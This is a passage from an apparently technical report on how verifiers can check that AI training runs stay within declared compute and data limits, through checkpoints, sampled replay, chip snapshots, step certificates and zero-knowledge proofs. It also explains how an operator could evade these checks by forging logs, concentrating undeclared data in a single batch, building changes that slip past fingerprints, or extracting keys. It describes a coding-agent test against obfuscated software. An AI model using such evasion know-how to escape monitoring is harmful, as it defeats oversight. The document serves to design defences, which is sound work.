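Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so an operator could keep one in full and store only the differences for those that follow. A common method compares two checkpoints bit by bit, writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and then compresses the long stretches of zeros. The operator can still recover every bit of the original. If the operator hashes the state before compressing it, the compression makes no difference to the verifier.

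*Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports that the differences between BF16 checkpoints of Amber, an open language model, compressed to as little as 38% of their original size late in training. *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots* (2025) explains why they don't shrink further. In checkpoints of the open model BLOOM, the lowest bits of each number kept changing even when training had nearly finished, although the highest bits rarely did.

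The full state is harder to compress. Compressing its BF16 weights saves nothing, since the operator can leave them out anyway. Nearly all the FP32 numbers change at every step. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports that at most 0.2% of a small robot-control model's FP32 weights stayed the same from one fine-tuning step to the next.

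By a rough calculation, storing the differences between checkpoints might save about 1.5 bytes per parameter on the weights. If 1,000 steps of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's typical peak size, 0.000036, point in unrelated directions, together they move a weight by about 0.001. For a weight near 0.02, that changes roughly the last 20 of its 32 bits, and the other 12 compress well. Storing differences saves much less on the optimizer values. After 100 steps, less than 1% of Muon's old running average is left, and Adam's average of the gradient usually fades faster. For the reference run with Adam, storing differences might reduce a checkpoint without the BF16 copy from 24 to 21 TB. This is a useful reduction, but saving checkpoints half as often would reduce the total data written by more.

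### How many BF16 weights change at each step

Differences are much smaller during reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of BF16 weights were identical before and after each step in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Almost every weight had received a gradient, but the steps are so small that a weight's FP32 master copy usually changes too little to round to a different BF16 number. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports a similar result for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, where only 1.27% of the parameters that changed in FP32 also changed in BF16.

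These small movements add up. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compares models before and after entire training stages. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the BF16 weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning typically left only 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

The evidence for pre-training, the long main stage that the reference run covers, is indirect. Miahi and Belilovsky identify the learning rate, which scales the size of each step, as the main influence on how many weights change, and pre-training uses larger steps. A typical step at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's peak learning rate covers about 30% of the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers near 0.02, so roughly a third of the weights of that size would change at each step, compared with at most a few per cent in Miahi and Belilovsky's runs. After 1,000 steps, nearly all the weights of that size would have changed.

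An operator could therefore record the BF16 weights at every step of reinforcement learning in little storage. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Miahi and Belilovsky's method reduces each update from 14 GB to 140 MB and still reproduces the BF16 weights exactly. At the same ratio, the reference model would need about 40 GB per step, so 1,000 steps would take 40 TB, less than two full-state checkpoints. A verifier could use these weights to regenerate the answers the model gave during training, but not to repeat the updates. Miahi and Belilovsky's analysis covers Adam, and they caution that other optimizers may behave differently, so an operator using Muon would have to measure the savings again.

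### Why lossy compression fails an exact check

Lossy methods make checkpoints smaller by rounding numbers or dropping small ones. They aim to keep the model training equally well without preserving the exact bits. *BitSnap* (2025) calls its compression "lossless with respect to model accuracy" because the error of GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, keeps falling smoothly. Such methods are good enough for recovering from a failure, but as *ULPack* (2026) notes, they do not reproduce the course of training exactly.

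If the operator commits to a hash of the original state but keeps only the rounded one, it can never produce a file that matches the hash. Committing to the rounded file fixes this, but a replay from that file would drift from the real run, and the verifier would have to decide how much difference to accept.

The operator could make the replay exact again by loading the rounded checkpoint back into the chips and continuing training from it, so that the run and the replay start from the same numbers. The rounding would then become part of the training, and any harm it did to the model would accumulate with every checkpoint. A full-state checkpoint costs about $1,400, so few operators would have a reason to take that risk.

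## The case for occasional checkpoints and sampled replay

The least demanding way to verify a training run is to keep some of the checkpoints that the operator writes anyway and rerun a few of the training segments between them. For the reference run, keeping the full state every 1,000 steps, or about every two hours, adds 1.7% to the cost of training and hardly slows it. Shavit argues that low cost also matters politically, because operators would accept an extra 1% on every dollar of training compute far more easily than an extra 20%. He also thinks the history of arms control suggests that the strictest verification measures can make states less likely to comply.

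Such sparse records leave gaps of 1,000 steps, so the case for them depends on how well a verifier can tell what happened during those gaps.

### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into a procedure, mainly for ownership disputes, in which someone steals a model and claims to have trained it. The real trainer can win such a dispute by producing a training history that a thief would not have.

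At every step, the operator logs which examples were in the batch, a hash of those examples and the settings in force. Every *k* steps it also saves the weights. It encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The verifier then works through the log as follows:

1. Check the starting weights. If the operator says they were random, a statistical test shows whether each layer's weights fit the declared distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof.
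2. Measure how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. Choose the segments with the largest movements, up to a fixed number for each pass through the data.
4. Obtain the data for those segments and compare them with the logged hashes.
5. Load the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, train for *k* steps on the logged batches, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

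The verifier accepts a segment if

distance(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where W′ₜ₊ₖ is the verifier's own result, Wₜ₊ₖ is the recorded checkpoint and δ is the tolerance.

Jia and colleagues log only the weights, which is not enough to replay a run that uses Adam or Muon. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also saves the optimizer values, the random-number generator's state, and the run's position in the learning-rate schedule and the data. Leaving any of these out can make a replay diverge from the original run, even when the saved weights look plausible.

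The tolerance, δ, allows for honest differences between replays, which *OVIG* (2026) traces to differences in chips, low-level software and the order in which numbers are added, among other causes. Jia and colleagues suggest calibrating δ beforehand, for instance to the average size of a few ordinary updates. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) divide the distance by how far the weights moved during the segment, so that the same standard works for long and short segments. Under either rule, a change to the weights smaller than the tolerance will pass.

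Exact replay would remove this slack. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but they used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. Pre-training across 20,000 chips is a far larger computation, so a verifier of the reference run should still plan for some tolerance.

### How much a few replays can catch

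With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the reference run has 500 segments, and repeating one costs about $84,000. Ten replays cost $840,000, or 2% of the cost of training. If the operator has falsified half of the segments, ten random replays will almost certainly find at least one false segment. The chance falls to about 90% if a fifth of the segments are false, 65% if a tenth are, and 10% if 1% are.

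If the false steps are bunched together, checking whole segments is less effective than spending the same computation on single steps. The 3,200 single-step checks in the earlier example would repeat 0.64% of the run, and the same amount of computation would replay only three segments. But if the operator has scattered 500 false steps evenly, one to a segment, replaying any single segment could expose the fraud. This works only if the replay is precise enough to detect one wrong step in a thousand, and a tolerance as wide as a few ordinary updates might well hide that step.

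Checkpoints and sampled replay are more likely to catch violations on the scale that worries Shavit, who aims to detect runs that use at least twice the permitted computation. An operator that spread that much undeclared training evenly over the run would have to double the work in every segment, so replaying any segment should reveal it. If the operator concentrated it in a few segments, the weights would move unusually far between those checkpoints, which the verifier can see without replaying anything. Choi and colleagues concede that their checks would miss a modest amount of extra data in a small number of segments.

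Jia and colleagues had the verifier replay the largest movements because they expected forgers' errors to show up there. Xia and colleagues tested a similar idea. They ranked training steps by how unusual the reported losses and update sizes looked, then checked some of the most unusual steps and a random sample of the others. Compared with purely random checks, this cut the median auditing time by 49% and 67% in two tests with falsified learning rates. But skipped updates rarely looked unusual, and in a test where none of them ranked among the most suspicious steps, the audit took 38% longer than a random one. Xia and colleagues also used their knowledge of where the false steps were to set the number of checks, which a real verifier couldn't do. Combining targeted and random checks seems sensible, but a verifier shouldn't count on it to save time.

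The verifier also needs somewhere to run the replays. A trusted cluster of 400 chips, a fiftieth of the reference run's 20,000, would take more than four days to repeat one segment. Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask the operator to rerun the chosen segment on the operator's own cluster, saving checkpoints at closer intervals. The verifier then picks one of the shorter segments and repeats the request until the segment is short enough to replay on the trusted cluster.

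### Forged logs and the stricter standard

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers produced false proofs that took little computation to make and passed Jia and colleagues' original checks. This disproved the group's earlier argument that forging a log would take at least as much work as training the model.

Choi and colleagues responded by adding more records and checks. The operator must derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a random seed tied to the data set, so it can't choose either to suit a forgery. The verifier runs tests that need little computation on every segment, including a test of the data order described below, and replays any segment that fails one. It also replays some segments at random, in case the operator has falsified all of them in the same way and none stands out. Choi and colleagues report that this combination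 catches every attack in the Proof-of-Learning literature at the time, but they do not claim to have proved it secure.

More recent systems draw the segments only after the operator has committed. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the operator puts the checkpoints from each pass through the data into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The segments are then picked using a random number generated after publication, and the operator deletes the checkpoints that the verifier doesn't need. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect made-up runs from training statistics alone, but none of their detectors could tell them from honest runs, and only replay caught them.

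These results come from networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, millions of times smaller than the reference model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies proofs of this kind as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes. SciCheck and ReplayAudit, both from November 2026, are working prototypes, but far below frontier scale.

Shavit proposes a stricter requirement than Proof-of-Learning, called Proof-of-Training-Transcript, under which the verifier must establish that the transcript it receives is the original or very close to it. Proof-of-Learning guards against a forger who gains only if forging costs less than training. But an operator under a treaty has done the training itself, has the true transcript to work from, and might pay twice the cost of a run to hide that it broke the rules.

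His definition has two parts: a set of rules R that the operator follows while training and reporting, and a procedure V that the verifier follows afterwards. V must accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁. A transcript counts as false if its data differ from the real data by at least δ₃ inserted or deleted examples, or if its settings differ from the real ones by at least δ₄. The protocol is *J-efficient* if V needs at most J computing time. It is *F-hard* if turning the true transcript into a false one that V accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂ takes at least F time. In a good protocol, J would be far below the computing time needed for training and F far above it.

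Shavit does not offer such a protocol and says one may be far off. But he sees an advantage for the verifier, which is that the operator has to commit to its transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will use. Verifiers can therefore build up a secret collection of tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not disclose all its methods. An operator that can't rule out an unexpected test may decide not to risk cheating.

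### Snapshots taken by the chips

Shavit proposed the chips' random memory fingerprints to catch runs that the operator never declares.

A chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly interrupts the work at random moments, once every ten days on average. It copies the chip's share of the model's weights to the host and computes a hash of them. The operator keeps the weights. The chip either stores the hash in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it, sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and waits for a receipt before resuming. The moments have to be random because an operator that knew them in advance could load fake weights just beforehand.

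Inspectors later pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. For each hash, the operator must supply the hashed transcript of the run it came from. The two sides then replay the run in the trusted cluster from the last checkpoint before the snapshot, and compare the result with the weights the operator kept. The hash alone is not enough because a replay may not match the original bit for bit. In the reference run, a snapshot falls on average 500 steps after a checkpoint, so replaying to it costs about $42,000.

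The number of chips to inspect is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)] × Tₘ ÷ T

with

q = (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))

| Symbol | Meaning | Shavit's value |
|---|---|---|
| s | chips to inspect in each monitoring period | the result |
| p | desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| q | chance that inspecting one chip yields evidence | follows from the rest |
| H | number of operations above which a run counts as large | varies |
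| a | operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ (10¹⁵ a second) |
| C | chips the operator owns | varies |
| T | length of the run in days | 30 |
| Tₘ | length of a monitoring period in days | 30 |
| f | average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

H ÷ aT is the number of chips the run must have occupied, so H ÷ aTC is the fraction of the operator's chips that took part. The bracket with the exponential is the chance that a chip logged at least one snapshot in the period, which is 95% with Shavit's values. The formula applies to runs of at least 2H operations, because only snapshots taken after a run passes H operations are evidence of a large run.

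Shavit applies it to past and projected models. Two of the projections, which he names after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, lie on either side of the reference run's 3 × 10²⁵ operations:

| Projected run | H | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures seem to come from a simpler approximation, which overstates the number of inspections when a run uses a large share of the chips. The full formula gives about 45 inspections instead of 60. Shavit also estimates the staff needed to watch for runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as those in the table, this would take about 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA's 280.

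Suppose an owner of 100,000 chips uses one in five of them to carry out the reference run, which is twice the size of the limit. In the nearly 22 days that the run continues past the limit, each of these chips has an 89% chance of logging a snapshot. Inspecting one of the owner's chips therefore yields evidence 18% of the time, and inspecting 12 after the run ends gives a 90% chance of catching the violation. According to Shavit, using fewer chips for up to 100 times as long lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, and using more chips for a shorter time raises it.

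The snapshots cost little. The reference run's 20,000 chips would take about 2,000 snapshots a day in total, or one every 43 seconds. The other chips may have to wait during each one, but if every snapshot held up the whole run for a tenth of a second, the delays would add only about 0.2%, or $100,000, to the run's cost. The operator would have some 87,000 snapshots after 43 days. Even if each included a chip's entire 1.4 GB share of the full state, they would take up about 120 TB, little more than four checkpoints.

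Getting chips to take snapshots reliably is much harder than paying for the snapshots. Chipmakers would have to lock their chips so that they run only approved firmware, and many chips already sold lack the hardware for this. The firmware must also find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. There is also no simple way to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing unrelated work such as climate simulation. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and then another 4 years to reach enough chips.

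### Testing the data order by overfitting

Replay is too expensive to use on every segment, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test and found one in the way models overfit. Just after training on a text, a language model predicts it a little better than similar text it has not seen, and this advantage fades as training moves on. For a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they measure the advantage as

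M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

where the loss is the model's prediction error and the held-out texts are ones that the operator kept out of training. If the operator really trained on *d* between two checkpoints, M should jump from one to the next.

To test a claimed order, the verifier samples texts from one segment and counts how many jump by more than the median for the training data as a whole. If the order is invented, about half should. If 65 out of 100 do, the claimed order fits much better than a random one, since chance would produce a count that high less than once in 500 tries.

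Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose exact data order is public. On average, a model's advantage on text it had trained on was greatest at the checkpoint immediately after the segment containing that text. The pattern was clearer in larger models and was usually visible with only 1% of the data. It weakened towards the end of training, when updates become smaller, but in the 1-billion-parameter model it stayed clear until the last few checkpoints.

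A related test estimates how much of the declared data the operator skipped. The verifier finds the range containing the smallest jumps among held-out texts, say the lowest 10%, and calculates what share of the segment's texts fall into it. If only 0.5% do, the operator can have skipped at most about 5% of the segment, because skipped texts should behave like held-out ones. On GPT-2, with 1% of the data and 20 random seeds, this estimate consistently distinguished complete segments from those in which Choi and colleagues had left out 5%, 50% or 95%. It worked poorly on the smallest Pythia model and well on the two larger ones. Because the estimate is an upper limit, a high value is a reason to replay the segment but does not prove that anything is missing.

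Testing 1% of the data this way costs 1.3% as much as training, or about $550,000 for the reference run. The verifier needs only the weights from every checkpoint, so the operator can't delete any of them until the tests are done. No one knows whether the pattern holds in a model 2,000 times larger than the largest Pythia, although the trend with size is encouraging.

The overfitting test fails when the operator adds data. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more text from the same source to one segment, or 5% more from a collection of computer code, the declared texts looked normal, and the verifier cannot test texts it does not know about. The additions did show up as an unusually large movement of the weights, and replay confirmed them. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compared the test with their own system, which commits to every update, and found that the test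 could not reliably detect added data. They were promoting a rival method, but Choi and colleagues had already reported the same weakness.

This gap is serious because an operator would want to add forbidden kinds of data without declaring them. The overfitting test can confirm that the declared data went in, but the verifier still needs replay to show that nothing else did. With ten replays, the overfitting tests and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the scheme costs about 5% of the reference run, or $2.1 million. This is closer to Shavit's 1% than to his 20%, but it covers only the checking of a single declared run.

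### Recording every run

A snapshot from one chip does not show how large the training run was, because a chip's share of the weights in a brief experiment can look just like a chip's share of a frontier model. Shavit therefore requires a transcript for every training run that used a sampled chip. Since the operator doesn't know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose, it has to record everything it trains on monitored chips, including experiments and failed runs. Even a one-day experiment on 100 chips will leave about ten snapshots.

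The compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe leads to the same requirement, because an operator could hide a forbidden run in any unexplained chip-hours. SciCheck, by contrast, lets scientists experiment off the record and submit only the run they want verified. This is reasonable for checking a published result, but under a cap on compute it would let a developer leave a violation out of the record.

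How much this adds depends on how much else the operator trains. If experiments, failed runs and later stages of training together use three times as much computation as the reference run, and the operator records them at the same rate, the archive grows from 14 PB to 56 PB and its cost from $700,000 to $2.8 million. An owner who used 100,000 chips only for training for a year would use as much chip time as 42 reference runs. The archive would reach about 580 PB and cost $29 million, compared with $1.75 billion for the chips. In both cases, storage costs 1.7% as much as the computation.

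Small experiments need a different schedule because their smaller batches involve less computation per step. For example, training a model with 20 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, on 400 billion tokens costs about $3,400. With batches of 5 million tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would produce 80 checkpoints at $14 each, adding a third to the cost. It makes more sense to space checkpoints by computation than by steps. At the reference run's rate of one for every $84,000 of training, this experiment would need only its final state, and a verifier that doubted it could repeat the whole run for $3,400. The final states of 1,000 such experiments would take up 280 TB and cost about $14,000 to store. The main run and other large runs therefore account for nearly all of the archive.

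The steps an operator discards when it rolls back an unstable run are easy to overlook. A snapshot from those steps won't match a transcript that includes only the steps leading to the final model, so an honest operator could appear to have cheated. The operator therefore has to keep the data order and settings for the discarded steps too, but it usually needs no extra checkpoints if it keeps the one from which those steps began.

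Shavit would like to exempt some chips used for education and small-scale research, where compliance would be too burdensome. The inspections would then show only that no forbidden run took place on the chips the operator had agreed to have monitored.

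## The case for a commitment at every step

Checkpoints every 1,000 steps commit the operator to the state of the reference run at only 500 points. The operator can commit to the steps in between by publishing one short hash per step, which lets the verifier check single steps. Repeating one step costs about $84, compared with $84,000 for a whole segment. If 0.1% of the steps were falsified, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them and would cost about $270,000.

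A hash doesn't contain the state it commits to, so anyone repeating step 300,517 also needs the full state after step 300,516. No operator can afford to keep all 500,000 states.

One way to check a step is to load the last checkpoint before it and train forward. The design by Xia and colleagues does this. The operator hashes a record of every step, links each hash to the one before, and saves the full state at intervals. After the operator seals the whole record, a public source of random numbers determines which steps the verifier checks, though the prototype generates the numbers locally. With the reference run's checkpoint spacing, each check means rerunning 500 steps on average, which costs $42,000. Since 3,200 random checks would fall in nearly every interval between checkpoints, the verifier would end up repeating most of the run.

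A verifier who checks only the steps that are easy to reach can miss a falsified one. Xia and colleagues point out that an operator can falsify one step and compute all the later ones correctly from the corrupted state. Each of those later steps would pass a check.

Two other designs avoid the long replay. Liu and Sharma repeat a step immediately, while its starting state is still available. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the weights from recent steps in a rolling window.

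### How Training Witnesses records a step

Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, runs beside the training program on the operator's machines and writes a certificate with one record per step:

1. Before the step, it takes fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer values and hashes the batch.
2. After the step, it takes fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer values.
3. It derives a random number from the record so far and from a secret, which selects the step for replay with a probability of 1%.
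4. If it selects the step, it runs the declared update again from the same starting state and compares the results.
5. It adds the hash of the previous record and signs the new one.

The steps to replay are selected after both sets of fingerprints are made, so the operator can't cheat only on the steps that won't be replayed. Each signing key is used for one record. The system then derives the next key from it and discards it, so no one can later insert or rewrite a record.

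The fingerprint of the weights is a projection. For each weight matrix *W*, the system computes

R = WQ

where *Q* is a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns than *W*. It then hashes all the results into a single value. If each row of *W* has *d* numbers and *Q* has *l* columns, the row shrinks from *d* numbers to *l*.

Suppose an operator changes one row of *W* by δ. The fingerprint stays the same only if δQ = 0. Because *Q* is random, any *l* of its rows are almost certainly linearly independent, so no combination of them cancels out. A change that leaves the fingerprint the same must therefore alter at least *l* + 1 weights in the row. If *d* is 8,192 and *l* is 1% of that, or 82, the operator has to alter at least 83 weights. Liu and Sharma chose a projection because it is fast and because a verifier should be able to recompute it from a released model on hardware that rounds slightly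 differently.

The optimizer values get another kind of fingerprint. In each of several rounds, the system multiplies the values by secret random numbers and adds up the results. Two different states give the same sum in one round at most half the time, so 20 rounds would miss a substitution less than once in a million times. The system uses the same random numbers at the end of one step and the start of the next, so matching fingerprints show that nobody swapped the optimizer values in between. It then discards the numbers, so a verifier can't recompute the fingerprint later.

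For the batch, the system stores an ordinary hash and also a "rolling" hash of every run of *L* consecutive tokens:

H(r) = d(r)·a^(L−1) + d(r+1)·a^(L−2) + … + d(r+L−1) mod p

where d(r) is the token at position *r*, *a* is a fixed number and *p* is a large prime. To find out whether a passage was in the training data, a verifier hashes it in the same way and looks for the value in the certificate. If the value is missing, the passage was not in the recorded data. This makes it much easier to show that the operator left something out than searching 50 trillion tokens by hand.

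These rolling hashes take up far more room than the rest of the record. There is one for nearly every token, so at 8 bytes each they would total 400 TB for the reference run, twice as much as the tokenised text. Storing them would cost only about $20,000, but they are also a serious leak. From the formula,

H(r+1) − a·H(r) = d(r+L) − a^L·d(r) mod p

Anyone who has two neighbouring hashes knows the left side, and the right side depends on only two tokens. With a vocabulary of about 100,000, a reader can try every possible first token and see which one leaves a valid second token. If the certificate lists the hashes in the order of the text, a reader can recover nearly all the training data this way. That doesn't matter for open research, but an operator with secret data would need a different method for this part.

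The system must also ensure that a replay repeats the whole update and nothing else. It uses the export functions of PyTorch and JAX to turn the update into a program whose only inputs are the weights, the optimizer values and the batch. It measures the program's size too, because an operator could otherwise hide training data in the code.

### What the tests found

Liu and Sharma trained models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters on one or two GPUs and replayed 1% of the steps. For the largest model, split across two Nvidia H100 GPUs, the system slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19 and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Most of the delay came from copying optimizer values to the host and writing the certificate.

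A 19% slowdown would cost $8 million on the reference run, but the actual cost would probably be much lower because each chip would have less data to copy and more time to copy it. Each GPU in the test held about a billion parameters and finished a step in a fraction of a second, while a chip in the reference run has a tenth as many parameters and more than seven seconds per step. If so, most of the cost would come from the replays, at $420,000, or 1% of the run's cost. Nobody has tested whether the system can coordinate 20,000 chips.

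To measure detection, Liu and Sharma swapped undeclared text into the training data, added some, or left some out. The system caught nearly all the changes large enough to poison a model, judging by published attacks. The results closely matched their theory. If *k* steps are false and a replay always exposes a false step, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

This gives a 95% chance of detection for 300 false steps and 99.3% for 500, but only 1% for a single one. The tests spread the altered text evenly over the run, but a real operator could concentrate it. One batch of the reference run holds 100 million tokens, enough for tens of thousands of documents, and an operator that put all its forbidden material into one batch would go undetected 99% of the time.

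The guarantee is also weaker than the formula suggests against an operator that designs its changes around the fingerprint. During a replay, the system compares all the optimizer values but checks the weights only through the projection and one weight picked at random. Liu and Sharma prove that a false update escapes with a probability of at most

1 − 0.01 × G ÷ N

Ignoring the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, the guaranteed chance of detecting a false step depends on *G ÷ N*, where *N* is the number of weights and *G* is the smallest number the operator must have altered to leave the projection unchanged. If the operator altered every row and the projection keeps 1% of each, *G ÷ N* is about 1%. The guaranteed chance of detection is then one in 10,000 per false step, so the verifier needs about 30,000 false steps for 95% confidence. If the operator altered a single row of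 a 2-trillion-parameter model, the guaranteed chance is too small to be useful in practice.

Such an attack seems hard in practice. Liu and Sharma tried to optimise a 100-million-parameter model to behave differently on chosen texts without changing its fingerprint. Rounding errors still changed the fingerprint enough to reveal every attempt, and the attempts that changed it least also had less effect on the model's behaviour. A large operator could remove the weakness by also hashing all the weights. Hashing the full state on the GPUs at every step would cost about $90,000 for the reference run.

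The certificate grows roughly in proportion to the model's size. If this trend continued, the reference model's certificate would be 1,000 times longer per token than the largest tested model's. The verifier can read the certificate as a stream without storing it, and in the tests the memory this required stayed constant as the certificate grew.

Hardware failures could cause more trouble than the certificate's length. Liu and Sharma treat an aborted run as a rejected one, so that an operator can't keep restarting until the random selection misses its false steps. The reference run would fail about 410 times, so the system needs a rule that allows a run to resume from a checkpoint without giving a dishonest operator an extra chance at each failure.

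### Obfuscated software on the operator's machines

All of this depends on a program that the operator runs but must not be able to control. It contains the signing keys, the secret multipliers and the secret used for the random selection. An operator that extracted the keys could sign a certificate for a run that never took place.

Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program, scrambling its code so that the secrets are hard to find even for someone who can watch it run. They assume that the operator cannot copy the program's behaviour, extract its code or modify it undetected. Some of the checking code shares a Python interpreter with the operator's training code. The system checks for signs of tampering there, but Liu and Sharma describe this protection as best-effort.

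Liu and Sharma tested the obfuscation by giving the packaged software to Kimi K3, working as a coding agent, and asking it to work out the algorithm and produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. That is encouraging for a public leaderboard of research models, which is what they built, but it is weak evidence about a state that owns the machines, can read their memory and has months to work on the problem. They say they did not carry out a full professional security audit.

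They describe a stronger version that runs the trusted part in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), software that produces a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly, so nobody has to trust the machine. However, the measured overheads are for the obfuscated version. A verifier with its own trusted cluster could instead avoid the problem by sampling the steps itself and replaying them there.

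### Six roots for every layer

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a zkVM for the checks themselves, so that a verifier can test a training step without seeing the data, the weights or even the model's design. Before training, the operator commits to its data, starting weights and a machine-readable description of one training step. During training, the GPUs hash six tensors in each layer, and the operator publishes the roots in a chain. A challenge then proceeds as follows:

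1. The operator freezes the chain. The verifier reveals a random seed to which it committed earlier, and the seed selects the steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
2. The operator loads the weights for a selected step from its rolling window and repeats the computation on its own GPUs.
3. It feeds the resulting tensors into the zkVM as private inputs.
4. The zkVM checks that these inputs match the published roots and that the selected numbers follow from them under the committed description.
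5. The verifier receives a proof of about 200 KB, which a laptop can check in milliseconds.

Proving a calculation takes vastly more work than doing it, so the zkVM recomputes only part of the step. Most of the calculation in a step consists of matrix products, *C* = *AB*. Each number in *C* is found by multiplying a row of *A* term by term with a column of *B* and adding the results. The zkVM recomputes a random selection of the numbers in *C*, including the rounding that the GPU applied after each addition.

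If a fraction *f* of the numbers in *C* is wrong and the verifier wants the chance of missing them all to be at most τ, the number of random checks it needs is approximately

k = ln(1/τ) ÷ f

For f = 1% and τ = 10⁻²⁰, this gives 4,605 checks. The number doesn't depend on the size of the matrix, so it is enough even for a product with tens of millions of entries. Sampling reduces the number of constraints (elementary equations) for one step of Llama 3.1 405B from 5.5×10¹⁸ to 2.6×10¹³.

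Smaller errors need more checks. Detecting an error that affects 0.1% of the numbers with the same certainty takes 46,052 checks, and the checks will almost always miss a single wrong number. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use only 500 checks for the output of the attention mechanism, because recomputing one of those numbers takes much more work. That leaves about a 0.7% chance of missing an error that affects 1% of them.

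Rounding prevents the verifier from using a well-known shortcut that would otherwise make sampling unnecessary. The shortcut is to pick a random vector *r* and test whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes far fewer multiplications than computing AB. But A(Br) and Cr add the numbers in different orders and round differently, so the test would reject honest results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a version that tolerates rounding as an open problem.

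### Poseidon for proofs, SHA-256 for traffic

The design uses two hash functions because different kinds of arithmetic are efficient in the proofs and on the network hardware. The zkVM works with whole numbers modulo a prime. Poseidon consists of multiplications and additions of that kind, so checking one path in a Merkle tree takes about 1,500 constraints. SHA-256 rearranges and combines individual bits, which the zkVM has to simulate with arithmetic modulo a prime, so the same check takes about 150,000.

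Ordinary chips are better at handling bits than at arithmetic modulo a prime. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, configurable chips and network processors can compute Poseidon at less than 1 GB/s, while traffic between the servers of a large cluster reaches several hundred GB/s. The device that independently records this traffic therefore uses SHA-256. The training GPUs hash the tensors with Poseidon because the zkVM opens thousands of those paths for every matrix it samples.

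### What the challenges cost

A challenge to one operation would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about 20 seconds and cost $12. A challenge to one layer in one direction would cost about $60, and a challenge to a full step would cost about $14,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose 10,000 small challenges, 600 medium ones and ten full-step ones. They put the total at $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget.

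This mixture covers only a small part of most steps it touches. If 1% of the steps are false, ten full-step challenges have about a 10% chance of including a false one. The paper's security analysis assumes 1,000 sampled steps, which would almost certainly include a false one but would cost $14 million if each needed a full-step proof.

Even $14,000 is probably too low for a real step, because the calculation covers only one sequence of 2,048 tokens. The gradient for each weight is a sum over every token in the batch, which is 100 million tokens in the reference run. Fully checking one entry would therefore take 100 million multiplications instead of 2,048. The verifier would have to sample sequences too, and could more easily miss a few bad ones.

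A limit on total compute is much easier to enforce. An operator that trains on twice its declared data uses undeclared text in about half the steps, and opening seven random inputs exposes this 99% of the time. If the operator used only 10% more data than it declared, 49 openings are needed for the same detection rate. A model larger than the declared one would not match the committed description. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this kind of check would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

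### The overhead during training

The costs to the operator during the run itself are mostly estimates:

| Component | Share of training cost | Reference run | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | $0.7–3.4 million | Timed on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing six tensors per layer | 0.5–1.5% | $0.2–0.6 million | Estimate for software not yet written |
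| Rolling window of weights | under 0.1% | about $20,000 | Calculated from the model's size |
| Total | about 2–10% | $0.9–4 million | |

The hashing estimate is based on tests in which just reading the tensors from memory slowed training by 0.2%, and processing them with a simple program slowed it by 1.6% to 3.3%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect better software to reduce the slowdown to between 0.5% and 1.5%. They calculate that the GPUs have to hash about 35 GB per step at 80 to 120 GB/s, but the 35 GB again covers only one sequence of 2,048 tokens.

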